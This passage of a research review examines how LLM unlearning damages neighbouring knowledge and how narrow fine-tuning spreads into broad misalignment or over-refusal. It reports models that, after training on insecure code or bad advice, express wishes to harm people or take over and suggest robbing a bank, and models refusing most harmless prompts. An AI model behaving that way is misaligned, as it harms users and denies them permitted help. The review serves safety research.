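A ratio of 0 means the other passages were unharmed, and 1 means they were damaged as much as the target. The most useful predictor was the distance between the two sets' average positions in an embedding space. Unlearning one set did less damage to the other when the two were further apart.

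It is hard to tell how good the predictions were. For UNDIAL, one of the gentler methods, Su and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.90 on subject areas left out of the training data, but a separate table gives 0.59 for Llama under what they describe as the same test. Even predictions with the lower correlation could help a developer decide which forget sets to examine first. Su and colleagues didn't test RMU, which works on activations and might spread damage differently.

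Their model also predicted more collateral damage, relative to the forgetting achieved, when the passages in a forget set were very similar. If that is right, a tightly focused forget set isn't necessarily safer for the rest of the model's knowledge. But the evidence is weak, because the prediction combined 80 overlapping measurements, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found the same link between closeness and damage with facts about real people. Unlearning did more damage to retained facts that were closer to the forget set in the model's representations. When the researchers trained more often on the closest retained facts, the retention score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed. As in the experiments on refusal, distance explains much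 of what one might otherwise attribute to a concept's level.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that resembles the target only in phrasing. Peleg and colleagues asked unrelated questions with the same form as their Challenger questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a race after the starting gun. When GradDiff used the older training questions, accuracy on these fell from 36% to 6%. Even a forget set that covered exactly the right subject could therefore damage other knowledge that comes up in similar sentences.

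### Requests that miss what the model knows

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning with forget sets that don't match the model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues taught a model facts about invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove some of those facts. In one test, the forget set left out half of what the model knew about each target author. In another, it also included facts the model had never learned. The table shows the probability the model gave to the correct answers.

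| Facts | Before | After a request that left facts out | After adding facts the model never knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the unlearning request covered half of an author's biography, the model's knowledge of the other half declined only about as much as its knowledge of completely different authors.

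This seems to conflict with WMDP, where forgetting spread to questions outside the benchmark, and with *PreUnlearn*, where it spread through the subject area. The results probably differ because an invented author's birthplace is unrelated to the prizes they won, whereas virology papers share methods, terms and mechanisms. A developer may therefore have to list disconnected facts one by one but can remove a connected science using only a sample of it. The same connections would also spread the damage to legitimate parts of that science.

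Adding facts the model didn't know to the forget set hardly improved forgetting of the target, but it did much more damage to knowledge the model should have kept. Kim and colleagues call such a request over-broad, which depends on what the model knows rather than how broad the concept is. A developer who widened a forget set from pathogen enhancement to all of virology would add many facts that the model does know. But a forget set of specialist papers could easily include details that a small model never learned, and trying to remove those would damage other knowledge with little benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model first and building the forget set from what it consistently answers.

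### When some damage is unavoidable

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when a training step can't remove the target without harming the rest. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the forget set, which is the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that loss fastest, and let $g_r$ be the same for the retain set. Suppose that each step can have length at most $R$ and must raise the loss on the forget set by at least $Q$. The largest possible rise is $R\|g_f\|$, so the developer is asking for a fraction

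$$q=\frac{Q}{R\,\|g_f\|}$$

of the fastest possible forgetting. Chen and colleagues prove that every permitted step damages retained knowledge exactly when

$$g_r\cdot g_f \;>\; \|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|\sqrt{1-q^2}.$$

Equivalently, the angle between the two gradients is less than $\arcsin q$. At half the fastest rate, damage is unavoidable if the gradients are within 30 degrees of each other. At 90% of the fastest rate, the limit is about 64 degrees. How close a neighboring subject can be and still be spared therefore depends on how quickly the developer wants to remove the target.

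The condition treats the loss as linear over one small step, so it doesn't give the total damage from a whole training run. It also uses the average loss over the retain set. If that set is general Wikipedia text, a step can satisfy the condition and still damage the model's knowledge of virology, as long as lower loss on other subjects offsets it. A developer who wants to protect that knowledge has to measure it separately, which means deciding in advance which subjects to measure.

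### Separating the uses of one concept

Sometimes the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep belong to the same concept. *ConceptGuard* tests this with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts about 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. The benchmark's creators first fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to remove the harmful half. They subtracted a harmfulness score on harmful questions from a helpfulness score on harmless ones and called the difference contextual separation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

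| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

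Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. RMU did best of the unlearning methods tested, but it achieved only half the separation of a model that never saw the harmful texts. That model's low harmfulness may be partly due to its original safety training, since its harmfulness score was only 0.08 before the experiment.

The concepts whose harmful and harmless uses were easiest to separate differed between models. This is evidence against the line between harmful and harmless being sharper for some concepts than for others. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. *ConceptGuard* merges rare, narrow concepts into broader ones and doesn't test other levels of detail. It leaves out catastrophic hazards, so its results may not apply to biological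 weapons. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, models could partly separate them by style.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses the harmless half of these pairs to restrict what unlearning can change. The method runs harmless questions through the model and finds a set of perpendicular directions $V$ that account for, say, 95% of the activations' total squared length. It then limits the change $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights:

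$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

For an activation $h$ that lies entirely within the protected directions, $(I-VV^{\top})h=0$, so the layer's output stays the same. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, those directions took up about 8% of the available dimensions on average. That leaves most dimensions free to edit, but the hazardous knowledge may not lie in them.

The results suggest that much of it isn't. The table shows the version that trains the model on hazardous cybersecurity text, before and after.

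| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | General knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen refused far more harmful requests than before but could still pick out nearly as many correct answers about hacking. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general knowledge score fell by twice as many points. SmolLM3 almost never refused, before or after. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they already tend to give.

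All four models still answered more than 99% of harmless questions from *ConceptGuard*, but this figure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, correct or not. On Qwen, a version without the protected directions also showed no loss on this measure, so the measure can't show that the protection worked. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU.

### Features, parameters, documents and tokens

A developer has to choose which concept to remove, what to remove it from, and in what units. The size of the unit is separate from the breadth of the concept. For example, a developer could delete single words about every branch of medicine (a small unit and a broad concept) or whole papers about one laboratory technique (a large unit and a narrow concept).

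Dictionary features look like convenient units because people can read their labels. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Setting a feature to zero did little, so they had to set it to negative values. Suppressing single features made the model fail some questions with few side effects outside biology, but suppressing several at once caused at least as much collateral damage as RMU. Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, balanced unlearning against side effects better than standard methods by intervening only when a prompt activated enough of the relevant features. Their method therefore works more like a filter that uses dictionary features, and the knowledge stays in the model's weights.

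Changes to the weights can be concentrated too. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed only about 3% of Llama's parameters, in the parts that contributed most to its answers on hazardous biology. Changing a random set of the same size disrupted the pathways behind those answers about a third less. The concentrated changes also lasted better when the model was compressed by rounding its parameters, as companies often do. Compression brought back some of the knowledge that gradient-based methods had removed, because those methods change billions of parameters by tiny amounts. With the concentrated method, accuracy on the hazardous questions instead fell by another four percentage points. But the same 3% may also support a lot of ordinary biology, so a small set of parameters needn't correspond to a narrow concept.

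A developer that trains its own model can remove text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents about dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Li and colleagues had worried that users could restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, but these results suggest that doing so takes much more effort than undoing unlearning.

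Removing whole documents can also discard harmless text, though, because a medical history of the First World War may contain only one paragraph about chemical weapons. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced other abilities less than removing whole documents did. In their largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Both methods targeted medicine, so the gain came from the smaller unit, and the comparison doesn't test whether medicine was the right breadth.

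Xu and colleagues use tokens differently, penalizing only those that carry the fact to be removed. In "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", their method penalizes the title and leaves the rest alone. This lowered the share of target knowledge that tests could recover, on their scale, from 32.5 to 25.6, while retention fell from 71.9 to 70.4. The method works for names and titles, but hazardous expertise is often a procedure spread over many sentences, and it would be much harder to identify which words carry it.

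### Whether harmless parts leave any boundary

One argument is that there may be no right breadth. Most steps in a dangerous project rely on knowledge that is harmless on its own, such as how to grow cells or order equipment. If hazardous knowledge is just a combination of such parts, it has no natural boundary, and removing it would also remove the parts and the legitimate science that needs them.

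Li and colleagues partly accept this, noting that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. But a harmful combination can be distinguishable from harmless ones even when its parts are not. People can tell a phishing email from a letter to a friend, though both are made of ordinary words. Knowing which parts to combine, and what to do when a step fails, is also knowledge, and it appears in far fewer texts than the parts do.

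A developer doesn't need to remove every part either. If a project needs five pieces of knowledge and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right about 59% of the time. If unlearning cuts the model's accuracy on one piece to 10%, its chance of getting all five right falls to about 7%. The developer can pick the piece with the fewest legitimate uses. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they chose components that are mainly offensive.

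This reply has limits because an attacker may find the missing piece elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A capable model might also work out the missing piece from what it still knows. Removing only the assembled knowledge could then be enough for a weak model but not for a strong one, so the right breadth would depend on the model's reasoning ability as well as the subject.

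Researchers could test this safely with a harmless subject such as medicine. They would filter out only the texts that explain how to combine the parts, train models of several sizes on the rest, and check which models could reconstruct the missing knowledge. If the larger models could, developers would have to widen the target with each new generation of models.

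## How far training on one kind of harm spreads to others

A forget set doesn't determine how far forgetting spreads, and the examples used to train a new behavior don't determine how far that behavior spreads either. A model trained on a few thousand examples of insecure code could learn a narrow lesson ("write insecure code") or a broad one ("be harmful"). Since the examples fit both lessons, the one the model learns is evidence of which level of detail is easiest for it to learn.

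### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were malicious, and a few expressed a wish to harm people or take over.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues originally found misalignment rates of 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48. The lower rate is the better estimate, because they fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards for their interesting answers. As a control, they trained the model on secure code, and it didn't become misaligned.

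Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated sets of correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded to the incorrect advice in much the same way, so the loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the effect.

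These tests count malicious answers to harmless questions, not help with harmful requests. When Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, its responses to openly harmful questions barely changed. A model can therefore become broadly malicious without becoming much more willing to help someone build a weapon. This is evidence against a single concept of harm that controls both behaviors, because such a concept should have made them increase together.

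### Whether the broad lesson is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. One solution can be easier than another because it is more efficient, meaning that it fits the training examples equally well with a smaller change to the model's parameters, or because it is more stable, meaning that it still fits them after a small disturbance to those parameters. To compare the broad and narrow solutions, researchers need a model that has learned only the narrow one. They can try to produce it by penalizing any change in the model's answers on other subjects.

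Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrow solutions. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier, although other schedules or an explicit penalty might have produced a narrow one.

Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found that models learned most of an insecure-code task before becoming significantly misaligned. They saved copies of each model during training, and the last copy without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% by step 8 of 40. Training GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate reduced its misalignment by 76.5% and preserved 97.7% of its task performance.

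Both findings could be right if models first learn the narrow task and then drift towards the broad solution as training continues. The order also depends on the subject. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the progress, and stopping early enough to avoid it always reduced task performance by more than a tenth. Their test questions were about harm and human safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code, so some of the apparent spread in this case may be what the models were directly trained to do.

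### A persona as the broad concept

If models do learn something broad, it need not be a concept of harm. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after training on incorrect data.
2. They took the 1,000 features that rose most and steered the original GPT-4o along each one.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.
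4. They steered misaligned models away from those ten and found that misalignment fell.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. They suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate characters who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behavior changes broadly.

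The feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in their main experiments. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Steering with just one feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

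Still, no single persona feature explains all the misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behavior, and none of the mixtures matched a single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways.

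*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether training needs persona representations to produce broad misalignment. Blocking a set of persona directions during training prevented broad misalignment in Qwen2.5 14B, but it may have also stopped the model from representing characters of any sort. Blocking the directions after training removed only about a third of the misalignment, so the misalignment probably doesn't depend on a persona alone.

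### How much depends on the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment weakens as prompts get further from the training data, whereas a general evil persona should appear whatever the user asks. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between this distance and misalignment after training was −0.73. That figure probably overstates the link for individual prompts, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

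The format of the training data also affects how far harm spreads. Rewriting training sets in a different format without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into short computer functions, lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. If a model had learned only "be harmful" from the content, the change in format shouldn't have had such a large effect.

The internal directions that accompany misalignment also vary with the training data. In the model Olmo 3.1, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the code model's direction instead increased it to 15.3%.

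These results are stronger evidence against a single universal direction for misalignment than against personas, because training could strengthen a persona that appears mostly in conversations resembling the training examples. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling ordinary models to act evil, and found no consistent relationship with distance. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models, so it's hard to say how a prompted persona's behavior normally varies with distance.

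A third possibility is that models learn a style of answering. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a version of the effect that occurs without training, when the prompt contains harmful answers. Harmful content was necessary but not sufficient, and the effect was much stronger when the prompt presented the answers as behavior to continue. This fits the model copying a style or persona better than it fits the content alone activating a concept of harm.

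The effect is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. All 12 did after medical training. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect and saw models recover quickly after training on good advice, but this recovery mostly disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found rare misalignment across many subjects in a Qwen2.5 experiment.

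### Safety training on only some harms

Developers usually want the opposite kind of spread, where safety training on some harms protects against others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this on a version of Mistral 7B that gave harmful answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of it, each on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many harms for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

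To make the test fair, Del Pinal and colleagues removed examples that also belonged to a category they wanted to test. The harassment set contained nothing about weapons, and the set on illegal acts contained no misinformation. The narrowly trained models still improved greatly, both in general and on the missing categories. Even the weakest gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Narrow training worked less well than broad training, however.

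Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the safe answers according to four different ethical outlooks, and most of the models picked up the outlook as well as the caution. For example, a model trained on consequentialist answers about one kind of harm agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about strict moral rules. They take this as evidence that training selects a persona. The result could also reflect the vocabulary of the training answers, which would favor the explanation based on style.

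In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make refusal selective by editing fewer than 5% of a model's parameters. They trained one copy to refuse requests in a category and another to comply with them, then added the difference between the copies to the original model. The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B refused harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

| Requests about | Before | After the crime edit | After the hate edit | After the sexual content edit |
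|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9% | 92.8% | 85.0% | 92.2% |
| Hate | 78.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Sexual content | 55.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The edit for sexual content increased refusals about crime almost as much as the edit for crime did. This may be due more to the style of the training responses than to the kind of harm they addressed. The copies learned from stock openings such as "I must politely decline", which were the same for every category, so each edit could have strengthened a general tendency to refuse.

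### Whether over-blocking spreads as well

HarmBench, the safety test that Del Pinal and colleagues used, contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Kasliwal and colleagues did test Gemma on harmless instructions, and the three edits in the table made it refuse 1.2% to 3.2% of them. But they chose the strength of each edit to keep this rate low, and the instructions were easy, such as listing three adjectives that describe a day.

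López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used a harder test. They trained Qwen3 8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation, then measured how often it gave unsafe answers on three general benchmarks and how often it refused the safe prompts in XSTest. They also give published results for ThinkSafe, a similar method that trains the same model on many kinds of harmful request.

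| Training | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% |

Compared with ThinkSafe, training on politics alone made the model safer on other harms, but it also made the model refuse most safe prompts that sounded dangerous. The two methods differ in other ways, such as the length of training, so the range of harms trained on may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who saw only the middle column would choose the much less useful model.

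Training a model to refuse one narrow kind of request can make it refuse even requests that don't sound dangerous. When Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned six models to refuse requests about health, the models refused between 83% and 99% of ordinary harmless instructions. One of the supposedly harmful training prompts asked for three words on feeling unwell. A model trained on prompts like that can't use a concept of harm to work out what to refuse. Training on clearer harms may limit the spread, but not reliably. After the same training on hate, Gemma 3 4B refused 18.6% of harmless instructions and Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.8%.

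### Overlap between examples

The spread of refusal may need no special concept at all. Suppose that a training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss $L(x)$, where a low loss means that the model readily refuses request $x$. To a first approximation, the loss for another request $x'$ changes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla L$ is the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to refuse one request also makes the model more likely to refuse the other, whether or not the other is harmful.

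*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to explain over-refusal. Harmful prompts are very similar by this measure, so refusal spreads easily among them. After safety training, models rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that seemed toxic. The probability of refusing a normal prompt rose to about 10% during the early and middle stages of training. Xue and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which models learn to refuse in response to both harmful and harmless wording in the training requests.

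Two requests might have similar gradients because the model represents both as harmful, so overlap doesn't rule out a broad concept of harm. Harmless requests that look harmful help to separate the explanations. If a model had an accurate concept of harm and refusal training relied on it, refusals would spread to weapons and fraud but not to questions about how to kill a Python process. The 74% refusal rate on XSTest suggests a cruder concept, closer to "sounds dangerous". Emergent misalignment seems to need a different explanation, since it changes answers to harmless questions but mostly doesn't change responses to harmful ones. Personas combined with similarity to the training data fit that evidence better than a single concept of harm does.

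A developer can also change how far refusal spreads. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless political requests to the training data, each a close counterpart of a harmful one, and penalized the model for changing its answers to them. On new pairs of requests, wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model could learn to separate harmful political requests from similar harmless ones when given these examples, though refusal training without them had spread to many harmless requests.
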